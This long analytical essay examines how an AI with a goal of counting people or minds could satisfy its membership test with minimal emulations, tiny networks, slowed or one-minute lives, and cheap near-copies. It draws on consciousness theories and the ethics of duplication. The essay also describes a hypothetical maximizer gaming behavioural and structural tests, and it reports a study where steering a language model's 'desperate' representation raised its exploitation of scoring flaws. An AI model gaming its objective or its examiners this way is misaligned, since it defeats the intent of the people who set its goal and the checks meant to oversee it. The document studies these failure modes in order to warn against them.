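An accurate lookup table gives the same answers as the computation it replaces, so a test of behaviour cannot detect it, but a test of how the system produces its answers might. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches the original's outputs, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. By this standard, an emulation could use a table to speed up a calculation inside one neuron, but not a table of ready-made replies to common questions.

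They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not. An examiner who knew about the writer's childhood from another source could therefore catch the imitation. If an imitation passed every such test, the examiner would have to look inside it to catch it.

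Sharing machinery can save even more. Suppose that n minds each need a private part that costs p and a common part that costs s, and that one copy of the common part can serve all of them. The cost per mind is then

s / n + p

The full emulation in the earlier example needed 1,000 units. If a thousand such emulations could share 990 of those units, they would need 990 + 10,000 = 10,990 units in total instead of a million, or about 11 each. That is close to the 10 units needed by the stripped emulation in that example.

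The more similar the minds stay, the more storage and computation they can share. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap estimates that storing a human brain's connections at the spiking level would take about 8,000 terabytes, and emulations copied from the same person could all read from one stored set. But learning changes connections, so a copy that learns needs its own record of every change. Copies that receive different sights and sounds also need separate computations. A crowd of minds that learn almost nothing and experience the same thing at the same time would therefore need the least storage and computation. Talking to one of them for ten minutes might reveal nothing unusual, but following it for a year would show that it never developed. Whether such a crowd counts as many minds or only one depends on the counting rule.

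### A simpler world and a shorter life

An emulated person needs a simulated body and surroundings. The roadmap estimates that a detailed body takes around 10¹⁴ operations per second and a world convincing to all the senses takes several times that. It calls this a minuscule fraction of what the brain needs, which is right if the brain needs 10¹⁸ operations per second or more. If the body and world together take 5 × 10¹⁴, they add only 0.05 percent to a brain that needs 10¹⁸, but 50 percent to one that needs 10¹⁵. For a trimmed mind that needs 10¹², they would take 500 times as much computation as the mind itself. The more an AI trims its minds, the larger the share of the remaining computation it can save by trimming their world.

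The AI could simulate objects crudely wherever its minds are not looking closely, and they would often not notice. People overlook changes of up to 20 percent in an object's length when they are not paying attention to it, and of about 3 percent when they are. The AI could also put many minds in the same simulated room and calculate most of the room's physics only once.

Beyond that point the minds would start to lose something. The roadmap distinguishes a convincing world from a merely adequate one, such as that of a video game, which has sights and sounds but little to touch, smell or taste. It suggests that a person might adapt to an adequate world but would probably find it confining, and that a convincing one might be necessary only for long-term mental well-being. A test of happiness in the first hour could miss the difference. A test that followed people for years, or required them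 to have some contact with the real world, would be more likely to detect it.

Shorter lives save computation if the goal counts everyone who ever lives. An 80-year life lasts about 42 million minutes, so the same computation could run 42 million one-minute lives. None would need a childhood, because the AI could start each one from a stored adult brain with decades of memories. If asked about the past, such a person would describe a long and possibly happy life. To detect how short that life really was, a test would have to check when the emulation started running or require it to keep running for a certain time.

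If the goal instead counts the minds that exist at one moment, shortening lives doesn't reduce the computing power needed, but slowing the minds down does. An emulation that runs at a thousandth of normal speed needs a thousandth of the operations per second, so the same processors could support a thousand times as many. Each would live through less than nine hours in a calendar year. The saving has a limit because a slow mind takes up as much memory as a fast one. Requiring every life to last 80 years would prevent this slowing only if the years were measured in the time the mind experiences.

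### The brains mapped so far

Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of September 2025, whole-brain emulation had made meaningful progress only in small animals. The best-studied is the worm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. Researchers published the first map of its connections in 1986 after about 15 years of work, and roughly ten more individuals have been mapped since, but nobody has reproduced the worm's full behaviour. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, along with a body and surroundings, and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards a chemical. When its developers removed the connections between neurons, activity changed throughout the network and the simulated worm moved forward less well. Neuropeptides, small signalling molecules, affect much of the real worm's neural activity, but none of the worm models that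 Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them.

Researchers have also mapped the complete brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. A human sample of about the same size contained about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when the data came out. Mapping one whole human brain within ten years would take around 30,000 electron microscopes.

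Computers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but these networks don't emulate any particular person's brain. One team simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team had no map of individual human synapses, so it estimated the connections from brain scans that show only large regions.

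The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. This expense is an obstacle to making the first emulation, but it has little effect on m, because an AI would need to scan a brain only once and could then copy the result as often as it liked.

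The fly and worm brains give some idea of how far m could fall if a test accepted something of their size. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as many as 614,000 fly-sized networks of 140,000 neurons or 287 million worm-sized networks of 300. Comparing synapses is probably more realistic, since computation depends more on them. Estimates for the human brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, compared with about 50 million for the fly and 5,000 chemical synapses for the worm. The computation for one human emulation would therefore run between 2 million and 20 million fly-sized networks, or between 20 billion and 200 billion worm-sized ones. This assumes the same computation per synapse in all three animals, which may understate what the worm needs. Many of its neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so they may need more detailed models.

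The number of neurons doesn't measure consciousness or welfare. Elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, but it doesn't follow that they are three times as conscious or that their lives go three times as well. The worm's small network doesn't show that it feels nothing, either. An AI could work out how many worm-sized networks its hardware can run, but this wouldn't show whether any of them has a good life.

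## How little a system needs to pass as a person

Hardware that can run billions of worm-sized networks helps an AI with a population-count goal only if those networks pass the AI's test for what counts as a person. The test might be based on DNA, behaviour, brain structure, a theory of consciousness, or a checklist of what makes a life flourish. Under each of these tests, the system that passes with the fewest resources is usually very different from a person.

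### DNA and brain structure

Many things besides people would pass a test for human DNA. Laboratories grow human cells in dishes, and each cell normally carries a full set of human DNA. If the counting rule treats every cell as a separate being, a tank of cultured tissue weighing as much as one adult would count as trillions of beings. If the programmers required a whole living body instead, the AI could grow bodies that have just enough brain to keep the heart and lungs working and would never wake up. Each body would still need fairly large resources, but this version of the test excludes emulations altogether.

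Suppose the programmers want to include emulations, so their test compares a system's neurons and connections with those of a typical human brain. A paused emulation would pass, because it contains every neuron, connection and memory that the scan captured, yet it takes up only storage and no processor time. Requiring the emulation to run does not help much unless the test also sets a minimum speed, because a program that updates once a year still counts as running.

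A test that required typical brain anatomy would also exclude some people. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) reproduces a scan of someone with a greatly reduced brain volume who lives a normal life and has no cognitive problems. If the programmers relaxed the requirement to include this person, the AI could leave out just as much of the brain in every emulation, whether or not the emulation functioned as well without it.

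### Behaviour and checklists

The simplest behavioural test is to ask a system whether it is flourishing, and a one-line program that prints "I am flourishing" passes. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain why self-report is not enough even for someone who thinks consciousness consists entirely of behaviour. They would look for responses that stay coherent over time, vary with how much is at stake, and fit what the system does next. For example, a system that reports being confused should then ask clarifying questions, slow down or make more mistakes. They add that someone with this behavioural view could already judge that current language models partly pass.

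With a test like this, each system that passes would need more resources, but an AI might still satisfy the test with miserable people. It could emulate an unhappy person and alter only whatever produces answers about happiness, leaving the person unhappy. Comparing the answers with later behaviour would catch crude versions, but an emulation that also acted cheerful would be harder to detect.

The AI can satisfy a checklist of flourishing, such as the five-part standard of well-being mentioned earlier, with a minimal instance of each item unless the list specifies how much is necessary. It could give a mind a moment of pleasure, a few seconds of absorption in a puzzle, the solution, and a belief that solving it mattered. It could meet the relationship requirement for two such minds by having them exchange a single message. People who write these lists are thinking of friendships and projects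 that take years. Setting a required amount for each item would bring the result closer to that.

### The small network argument

Scientific theories of consciousness try to identify what separates a system that feels something from one that does not. That makes them look like a better foundation for a test, but Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) point out in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that such theories demand little. For each theory they examine, they describe a network of a few neurons that meets the theory's conditions, although few people would consider the network conscious.

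According to one theory, consciousness comes from recurrent processing, in which signals also travel back from later neurons to earlier ones. Experiments support this theory, since consciousness disappeared when experimenters suppressed recurrent processing. But two neurons that send signals to each other form a recurrent system, so if recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, those two neurons are conscious. Similarly simple systems would satisfy the other theories.

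| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that meets the condition |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | 2 neurons, each connected to the other |
| Linking perception to action | 2 neurons, arranged like a thermostat's sensor and switch |
| Synchronized firing | 3 interconnected neurons |
| Resonance between competing neurons and their inputs | 7 neurons: 3 that compete, 3 that supply input and 1 that controls vigilance |
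| Complex connections | 9 neurons in 3 groups |

The nine-neuron case is the most surprising, because complexity seems to be exactly what a tiny network lacks. The complexity theory in question looks for a cluster of neurons that has only loose connections to the rest of the network and a rich repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues put nine neurons in three groups with very weak connections between the groups, which takes care of the loose connections. For the rich repertoire, they describe each neuron's state with p binary digits, which allows 2ᵖ states. The three neurons in a group settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on. The time needed to settle all p digits is

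100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds

which stays below 200 milliseconds however large p becomes. With ten digits, each neuron has 1,024 possible states and the group agrees in 199.8 milliseconds. No physical neuron could keep halving its voting time forever, so the example exposes a gap in the definition of complexity and is not a practical design. An AI would not need the extreme version, however, if a few digits were enough to pass.

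Herzog and colleagues think recurrence, attention and complexity are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and they offer their argument as a benchmark for future theories. A theory that mistakes a necessary condition for a sufficient one could be disastrous if an AI with a population-count goal used it to decide what counts as a person. If a test based on that theory accepted a pair of recurrently connected neurons, the AI could make 43 billion passing pairs with as many neurons as one human brain contains.

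Even if a test for a flourishing human required more than consciousness, the AI could satisfy each requirement with a separate component. For example, it could attach a two-neuron loop to a chatbot, so that the chatbot handles the conversation while the loop meets the condition for consciousness. To exclude this, the test would have to establish that the same process makes the system conscious and produces what it says.

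### Thirteen theories and four criteria

Doerig and colleagues assessed 13 theories of consciousness against four criteria, one of which is how a theory deals with the small network argument. Two others are whether it explains the difference between conscious and unconscious cases in experiments, such as when a viewer sees an image on some trials and misses it on others, and whether it can determine which systems besides awake humans are conscious. The fourth is the unfolding argument. For any network with recurrent connections, a network whose signals only travel forwards can produce essentially the same outputs from the same inputs. If only the recurrent one is conscious, no behavioural test can distinguish the two, and an AI facing such a test could build whichever used fewer resources.

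Small networks pose a problem for two leading theories of consciousness. One is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for entry into a central workspace that broadcasts it to the rest of the system. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) consider an objection based on a network of just five neurons. Two sensory neurons feed a workspace made of two more, one that controls entry and one that processes what enters. The processing neuron sends signals back to the sensory neurons and on to a fifth neuron, which moves a robotic limb. They accept that this network comes close to meeting their conditions for consciousness and that adding a few more neurons might be enough to meet them.

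Higher-order thought theory holds that a mental state is conscious when the mind also represents itself as being in that state. Doerig and colleagues observe that if this means only a two-stage computation, every two-stage computer program is conscious. A defender could insist that "thought" means the kind of thinking humans do, which excludes the programs but leaves it unclear what besides humans could have such thoughts. Doerig and colleagues suspect that several theories cannot avoid both problems at once.

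Anyone writing a membership test faces the same choice. An AI can satisfy a precise, general definition of consciousness with a very simple system, while a definition tied closely to the human brain may exclude conscious digital minds. Excluding them is the safer mistake for a count, though it also has drawbacks.

### Accepting tiny minds

Some theorists accept that very small systems are conscious. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is how much of a system's causal power over its own states would disappear if the system were cut at its weakest link. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that consciousness exists in small amounts even in some simple systems, though not everywhere. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) uses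 a system of only two units, which has a Φ above zero and is therefore minimally conscious on the theory. A network whose signals only travel forwards has a Φ of zero, so the two-neuron thermostat would not qualify. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) starts from a different idea, that brains constantly predict their inputs, and also allows that small networks with the right organization have a simple and limited consciousness.

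Albantakis (2025) argues in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that any complete theory has to state sufficient conditions for consciousness, and that some system will be the simplest one that meets them. Albantakis considers it unscientific to add a minimum size or a requirement for living tissue merely to avoid an uncomfortable result, because an added condition should explain something.

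Herzog and colleagues object that if two separate three-neuron systems are each conscious, connecting them might produce one mind, leave two, or create several new ones. By the same reasoning, a human brain could contain billions of tiny minds alongside the one the person knows about. Integrated information theory addresses this with a rule that, among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest value of integrated information is conscious. Doerig and colleagues find the rule too imprecise about where to look for the highest value, since on one reading the whole universe would be the only conscious thing.

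If an AI used integrated information theory to test which systems count as people, it could check exactly only idealized models of tiny networks, the kind its programmers least want it to build. Albantakis explains that calculating Φ is feasible only for very small networks, typically three to six units in published examples, because the number of states and possible cuts grows exponentially with size. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, add that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one.

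The theory might also exclude emulations. Albantakis describes work on a model of a standard computer simulating a simple integrated system. The computer's causal structure was very different from the system's. On this theory, an emulation running on ordinary hardware could behave exactly like a person without having the person's experience. A two-unit circuit could therefore pass a test based on the theory while such an emulation failed it.

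Programmers could try to exclude the circuit by requiring a Φ at least as high as a human's. But according to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), a lattice built from a single kind of logic gate could be more conscious than a human under this theory. Barrett and colleagues argue against simply reading a high Φ as more consciousness and suggest replacing the single number with several. An AI with a fixed threshold for Φ would still have reason to build the lattice.

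### Asking for more

Anyone who denies that the small networks are conscious needs to say what they lack. Size alone is a poor answer. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason why this should be more conscious than three neurons in a line. If the missing feature is attention, one extra input could give a small network a form of it. Cognitive ability is a poor answer too, since a basic calculator can find the square root of 2 better than most people and presumably feels nothing.

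Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider more demanding conditions, including the ability to think, to act as an agent and to have a point of view. A five-neuron network would probably fail all of these, but they believe a language agent, a program that uses a language model to form plans and act on them, could meet them. The agent they describe has separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, and a central workspace that holds 50 selected items at a time in their example. They think engineers could build it with existing technology and that it would be conscious if global workspace theory is right. They suggest that the agent could keep a list of the changes its own actions cause, in case having a point of view requires distinguishing those changes from others. Adding these conditions would raise the minimum from a handful of neurons to something like this agent,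 which might still need far less computation than a detailed brain emulation.

A test could also make context a condition. Researchers developed global workspace theory mainly to explain why some information in a human brain is conscious and some is not. Human brains may share some further feature that the theory leaves out, so a system with a workspace is not necessarily conscious. Albantakis describes a cautious reading on which a workspace is enough for consciousness in healthy adults, but this implies nothing about very different systems. A test based on this reading would accept only humans or systems very much like them.

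Albantakis's objection to arbitrary conditions has less force against a membership test, which is meant to prevent a bad outcome rather than explain consciousness. For such a test, how hard a condition is to fake matters more than how well it fits a theory. A voting age is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because people cannot easily change how old they are. A minimum number of neurons would work badly because an AI could pad a two-neuron loop with billions of very simple neurons that do nothing useful.

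### The gaming problem

Researchers who assess real AI systems face a related difficulty they call the gaming problem, in which a system can show the markers of consciousness without having what they are meant to indicate. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that developers train current systems to mimic human speech, including descriptions of feelings, so a system that talks about its experiences may only be imitating a conscious person. A model could also produce such reports in order to meet the criteria for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a language model learned to talk about pain from people who feel it, whereas an animal that shows signs of pain did not learn them by imitating other creatures in pain.

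*When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem and proposes partial remedies. It recommends that assessors look for evidence in a system's architecture, treat behaviour alone with caution, and look for agreement across five dimensions: conscious experience, good or bad feelings, awareness of one's own thinking, a sense of continuing through time, and agency. Mikeda applies this approach to Replika, a companion chatbot that many users believe is conscious. Replika has memory that lasts between conversations and writes reflective diary entries, but Mikeda traces the entries to how its designers prompt it and finds no credible architectural evidence that anything feels good or bad to it.

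Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an assessor can examine a system: its behaviour, the computations it performs, its physical causal structure, how it functions as an organism, and how it interacts with its environment. Two systems can behave identically but perform different computations, or perform the same computation with different causal structures. Their model therefore gives more weight to evidence about these finer details than to evidence about behaviour. It combines the evidence at each level with the assessor's estimate of how likely consciousness is to depend on that level.

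An experiment on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what evidence from inside a system can look like. Researchers found patterns of activity in the model for 171 emotion concepts. When they strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the rate at which the model exploited flaws in a task's scoring rose from about 5 percent to 70 percent. The pattern therefore affects what the model does, which a learned phrase about desperation would not show. The researchers took no position on whether the model feels anything.

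These frameworks leave much room for disagreement. In illustrative assessments of current language models, Chandaria and colleagues obtained probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on their assumptions. They warn that this is not an established range. An AI that used such a model to maximize its expected count would value the same program about 80 times as highly at the top of this range as at the bottom, which could easily change what it filled its hardware with.

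The remedies would also work less well against a maximizer than against Replika. Agreement among several markers is good evidence when nobody designed the system to show them all, but an AI with a population-count goal would have every reason to build each marker on the list deliberately, including internal ones such as a workspace and a self-model. Finding those markers would then show that its products were conscious only if the list was right about what consciousness requires. Checking more levels would at least increase the resources the AI needed for each system that passed. Passing a test of all five levels might require something close to a living creature, provided high scores on the easy levels could not make up for failing the demanding ones.

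### Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) proposed a test that does not need to identify persons reliably. He was concerned about an AI that predicts people's behaviour by modelling them. The most accurate model of someone might be detailed enough to be a person, and an AI that tried out trillions of such models could create and destroy trillions of people without anyone intending it. The same danger would arise if an AI simulated candidate minds while searching for the smallest one that passes its membership test.

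A nonperson predicate takes a program or other system and returns 0 if the system is definitely not a person, or 1 for "don't know". It may return 1 for any number of nonpersons, but it must never return 0 for a person. An AI could safely run any model that received a 0. Yudkowsky imagined a collection of such predicates, with fast ones clearing most models immediately, but had no non-trivial example.

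"Don't know" has to be an available answer because a perfect test for every program is probably impossible. The wiki of the forum LessWrong derives this from Rice's theorem in computer science. According to the theorem, no program can decide, for all possible programs, whether they have a given property that depends on what they compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. A test can still be right about a limited class of programs, but some cases will remain unclassified, and for those the wiki recommends treating possible persons as persons.

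That advice makes sense when the aim is to avoid harming anyone, but a head count needs protection against the opposite mistake. Let N be a nonperson predicate and T a membership test. Their requirements are

for N: if x is a person, then N(x) = 1

for T: if T(x) = 1, then x is a person

A predicate that returned 1 for everything would meet the requirement for N, but it would be useless because it would never rule anything out as a person. Used as a membership test, it would count every pebble as a person. Even a very good nonperson predicate would be dangerous as a membership test. If it ruled out all but one kind of non-person, the AI could earn its whole score by mass-producing that kind.

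Precautionary rules have the same bias. Mikeda cites an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that a chance of consciousness as low as about 1 in 1,000 is enough to warrant moral consideration when the possible harm is severe. An organization could reasonably use that threshold to decide whether to study a system's welfare, but an AI that earned a point for every system above it could fill a data centre with programs that almost certainly feel nothing.

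A test strict enough for a count would reject some real persons. If it accepted only biological humans, the AI would have no reason to protect a conscious emulation and could delete it to free up hardware. Programmers could combine the strict test with a nonperson predicate. The AI would earn points only for systems that pass the strict test, so it would have no incentive to create borderline ones, and it would be forbidden to harm any system that the predicate fails to clear. Both tests would have to be reliable, and nobody has a reliable version of either for digital minds.

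### A meagre mind or no mind

A bad membership test can accept real minds with very little in their lives, or things that have no experience at all. Cultured tissue and a program that prints one sentence almost certainly have no experience. An emulation with a few seconds of memory might be a real mind. Whether a two-neuron loop experiences anything depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

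If the systems the AI made had no experience, a trillion of them would usually be no better than none, and making them would use up resources that could have supported people. If they were real minds, their interests would matter. They might suffer, and switching them off could be wrong even if creating them had been a mistake. Requiring a minimum level of welfare could improve the lives of real minds, but it wouldn't stop the AI from making systems with no experience if a program that reports high welfare could satisfy the requirement.

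On some accounts, a being can matter morally without any experience. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which restricts its own argument to AI systems that feel nothing, discusses several of these accounts. Some base moral status on complex preferences and goals, and others on agency or relationships. Cultured tissue would not meet their criteria, just as it fails tests for consciousness, but a language agent with lasting goals might.

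## Whether copies add to the count

A membership test applies to one system at a time, so if a mind passes, every exact copy of it passes too. The counting rule determines whether a million copies score a million points or one. The difference matters to a maximizer because copying a mind takes far fewer resources than making a new one. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that if engineers found a way to run one emulation on less hardware, every copy would benefit.

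### Duplication and Unification

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains that are identical down to the last atom and in the same conscious state, and asks whether they produce one experience or two. Duplication is the thesis that there are two experiences, which feel exactly alike but are separate. Unification is the thesis that there is only one, which both brains produce.

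How many experiences there are is a different question from how many people there are. Bostrom allows that one person might have two experiences at once, or that two people might share one. A goal that counts humans also needs a way to count people. Whoever writes the goal could accept Duplication and still insist that Alice and her exact copy are one human.

Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. Suppose someone is thinking of copying a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so as far as suffering is concerned there is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds this very hard to believe. Torturing someone would be no less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else.

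He then considers the possibility that the universe is infinite, in which case random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, every possible pain and pleasure would already exist, so nobody could add to them or prevent any. Observations would also stop being useful as evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers would wrongly measure 3.1, but we can trust our own reading because those observers are much rarer. If identical experiences merged into one, the experience of reading 3.1 would be just as common as that of reading 2.7.

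An even odder consequence of unification is that your brain might stop producing experience tonight because it had entered a series of states that a brain in a distant galaxy went through.

Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification in the literature, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same signals. A surgeon swaps matching small pieces, one pair at a time, until the brains have exchanged all their matter. If you are one of them, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you finish on the other side. Zuboff seems to conclude that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where the person is. There are two working brains throughout the operation, and under Duplication, each has its own experience.

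### One individual in two places

Some people have the opposite intuition about copies. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, asks readers to suppose that they live in a simulation, that 100 identical copies of it are running, and that the organization maintaining them is short of money. It can either keep one copy for certain or take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so an AI that maximized the expected number of instances would be indifferent. Dai would keep the one copy, and suspects most people would too.

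Dai's explanation is that extra identical copies add little as long as one survives. The same intuition might explain why people see so little value in a universe that an AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind.

A commenter on the post applied this to Bostrom's example of torture. The commenter held that two synchronized copies are "one individual in two places", and that the second copy makes things worse only because it might diverge and become someone else. Another commenter replied that copying people does not remove anyone's responsibility for what happens to the copies.

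The simulation example is weaker evidence than it looks, because it combines the number of copies with the risk of losing everyone. One commenter attributed the preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another objected that people are risk-averse about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, and that whether copies lose value in the same way is the point in dispute. A third thought indifference would seem more reasonable if someone else had secure funding for another 50 copies. This suggests the original preference may be mostly about making sure a world continues. Copying a brain in pain carries no such risk, so it is a cleaner test, and it favours Duplication.

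One can also accept Duplication and still think that copies add no value. Kent points out that repeated lives could involve separate experiences and yet be worth no more than one life. But this view seems to imply that repeating an agonizing life adds nothing bad. Someone could treat good and agonizing lives differently, but would need to explain why.

### When one mind becomes two

If copying a mind creates a second experience, there should be some point at which the second one begins. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious and imagines one made of copper wires. He first pictures a plane running lengthwise through each wire. Engineers then put a thin sheet of insulation along that plane. Finally, they pull the two halves apart, leaving two computers running the same program.

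Bostrom argues that the second mind begins when insulation is placed between the two halves of each wire, rather than when the halves are moved apart, which changes only their location. Without the insulation, if something blocked one half of a wire, current could flow around the blockage through the other half. With it, each half would respond to its own inputs, even if those inputs were identical.

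If copies add to the count, an AI that earned a point for every separate experience could double its count by slicing its computers in half lengthwise, with hardly any new material. In Bostrom's idealized computer, the strength of the current has no effect on the computation, so the AI could keep slicing until the wires were too thin to work reliably. Kent draws a different conclusion from the same image. Because one wire can be described as several thinner wires side by side, he finds it hard to draw a sharp line between one running copy and many. He thinks this makes it easier to imagine that even widely separated copies share a single set of experiences.

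Suppose the engineers insulate the circuit one component at a time. The first few insulated components make no difference, because a single logic gate is too simple to have an experience. Once a large enough part of the circuit has an independent twin, there is a second copy of whatever experience that part would produce by itself. This experience is only a fragment of the original, but it is fully duplicated.

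Suppose the engineers put a leaky barrier through the whole machine at once, and at each moment it lets signals across with some probability. There is one mind if signals always cross and two if they never do. Bostrom considers whether a barrier that signals cross only some of the time could produce a fractional number of identical minds, such as 1.78.

Bostrom argues that experience can come in fractional amounts, using the example of a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output only 99 percent of the time, but on one run every gate happens to be right. The computer goes through the same states as a reliable one would. If its gates gave random outputs, the same sequence would be a coincidence, and Bostrom doubts that it would count as running the program at all. He thinks it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact level of unreliability.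 He concludes that the amount of experience declines gradually as the gates become less reliable, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind.

The 0.85 refers to the amount of experience, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches. Pain would still hurt just as much, and colours would look just as bright. Bostrom also considers a more cautious description, in which there is no fact about whether the unreliable computer runs the program. Fractions would then be a way to make our ordinary concept of a mind more precise.

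Lucky runs would hardly affect a head count. If a program took a million steps and each had a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance of a perfect run would be about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵. Leaky barriers might matter more, because both halves do the same computation without any luck. If the counting rule rounded 1.01 minds up to two, the AI could count a second mind even with very poor insulation. Allowing fractions in the score would remove that loophole.

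### Copies that differ slightly

Kent compares the value of repeated and different lives in another thought experiment. Alice, Bob and several others are 21 and terminally ill, and there is just time to scan their brains. Engineers could emulate Alice's life N times or emulate N different people's lives once each. All the lives would be equally good, with rich simulated surroundings. None would affect the outside world, and no copy of Alice would know about the others.

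If each life has value V and values add up, running Alice's life N times and running N different lives are both worth NV, and repeating Alice's life is better because it takes fewer resources. Kent describes two intuitions that conflict with this. Replication futility is the view that running Alice's life N times is worth no more than running it once. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that running her life N times is worth less than running N different lives.

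The usual reasons for diminishing returns do not apply here. Someone who has eaten ten oranges gets less from the eleventh, but nobody in the example grows tired of Alices, and Alice cannot be bored by lives she doesn't remember. Kent still finds it hard not to feel that a billion identical Alices would be less good than a billion different people. He suggests that this feeling may come partly from a sense of fairness, since Alice would get N lives and everyone else would get none.

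Kent also finds some support for replication futility in Derek Parfit's work. Parfit discussed a machine that destroys someone and builds two replicas, and he judged this about as good as ordinary survival. The two replicas would together live twice as many years, but Parfit seems to have given this little weight, and Kent notes that he never explained why. Parfit was mainly arguing that duplication is not like death, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of what he would have thought about isolated copies.

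A count can easily exclude exact copies, but near-copies are still a problem. Kent supposes that each emulation has a small glitch, so that once or twice in a lifetime one dot in the person's field of vision is briefly the wrong shade. Such a glitch could hardly make a second Alice much more valuable, so if exact copies add nothing, near-copies should add almost nothing.

He applies this to an AI that tries to maximize the number of emulated human lives. It would find the life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere. If its programmers told it that identical lives did not count separately, it would make easy variations. Forty yes-or-no details, such as whether the front door is red or whether there is a cat on the stairs, give about 1.1 trillion different versions of one life. Specifying each version would take only 40 binary digits, so the rule would barely lower the AI's score.

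The programmers would therefore need a way to measure how different two lives are. Kent asks whether anyone could define a distance d(L, L′) between lives L and L′ and a function δ, equal to zero at zero, for which

if d(L, L′) < ε, then |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε)

This means that two lives that are close together have nearly equal individual values, but it does not limit what the second life adds. To limit that, the AI would also need a value for the whole collection of lives, V(L₁, …, Lₙ), that depends on the distances between them. Kent does not claim to have a suitable measure or a rule for combining the lives.

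Even with such a rule, the AI could look for meaningless differences that use few resources. Suppose each new life's score were its distance from the nearest life already counted, capped at one point. If the measure compared memories word by word, the AI could fill each mind's memory with a different string of nonsense. In *Eigenism*, a preprint on how people and AIs might value other beings, Hendrycks (2026) mentions a related weakness in standard measures of information, which score television static higher than a sharp photograph because static is harder to predict. Hendrycks suggests measuring only organized structure, which would rule out nonsense memories, but the AI could still give each mind its own invented alphabet.

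Measuring distance between real people's lives is also dangerous, since some measures would imply that members of certain groups matter less because they are so alike. Kent warns that arguments for such measures could be little more than disguised attempts to dehumanize people. He suggests that a sensible measure might treat any two people alive today as infinitely far apart for all practical purposes. It is less clear whether the same should hold for two worker ants from one colony, or for two sheep.

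A large enough population might bring the problem back for people too. If the space of possible lives is compact, a finite number of regions, each less than ε across, can cover it. Once there are more lives than regions, two lives must fall in the same region and so be less than ε apart. Kent points out that this might require more people than the universe could ever hold, and that the space of lives might not be compact.

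The AI would run out of distinct lives much sooner if it made minimal minds. If 20 binary digits could describe everything that ever happened to a mind, only 1,048,576 different lives would be possible, and a rule that ignored repeats would give the AI no reason to make more. Kent similarly suggests that lives barely worth living may be so drab that they are very similar to one another, and that a huge number of them might then be worth much less than the sum of their separate values. That would be a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but it depends on drab lives really being alike.

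### A penalty for redundancy

Hendrycks proposes a formula that reduces the credit for copies automatically. In eigenism, an agent values the well-being of others according to how much of the agent's own "pattern" they carry. The pattern includes such things as memories, relationships and values, and it can belong to a community as well as to an individual. The score for a pattern u is

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

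where w(i) is the well-being of individual i and c(i) is that individual's connectedness to the pattern. To calculate connectedness, Hendrycks adapts the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who contribute to a shared result. If the pattern consists of independent pieces of information, the formula becomes

c(i) = (1 / H(u)) × Σ H(X) / n(X)

The sum covers every piece X of the pattern that i carries. H(X) is the amount of information in the piece, n(X) is the number of individuals who carry it, and H(u) is the amount of information in the whole pattern. The only individual with a memory gets full credit for it. If a thousand copies hold it, each gets a thousandth of the credit.

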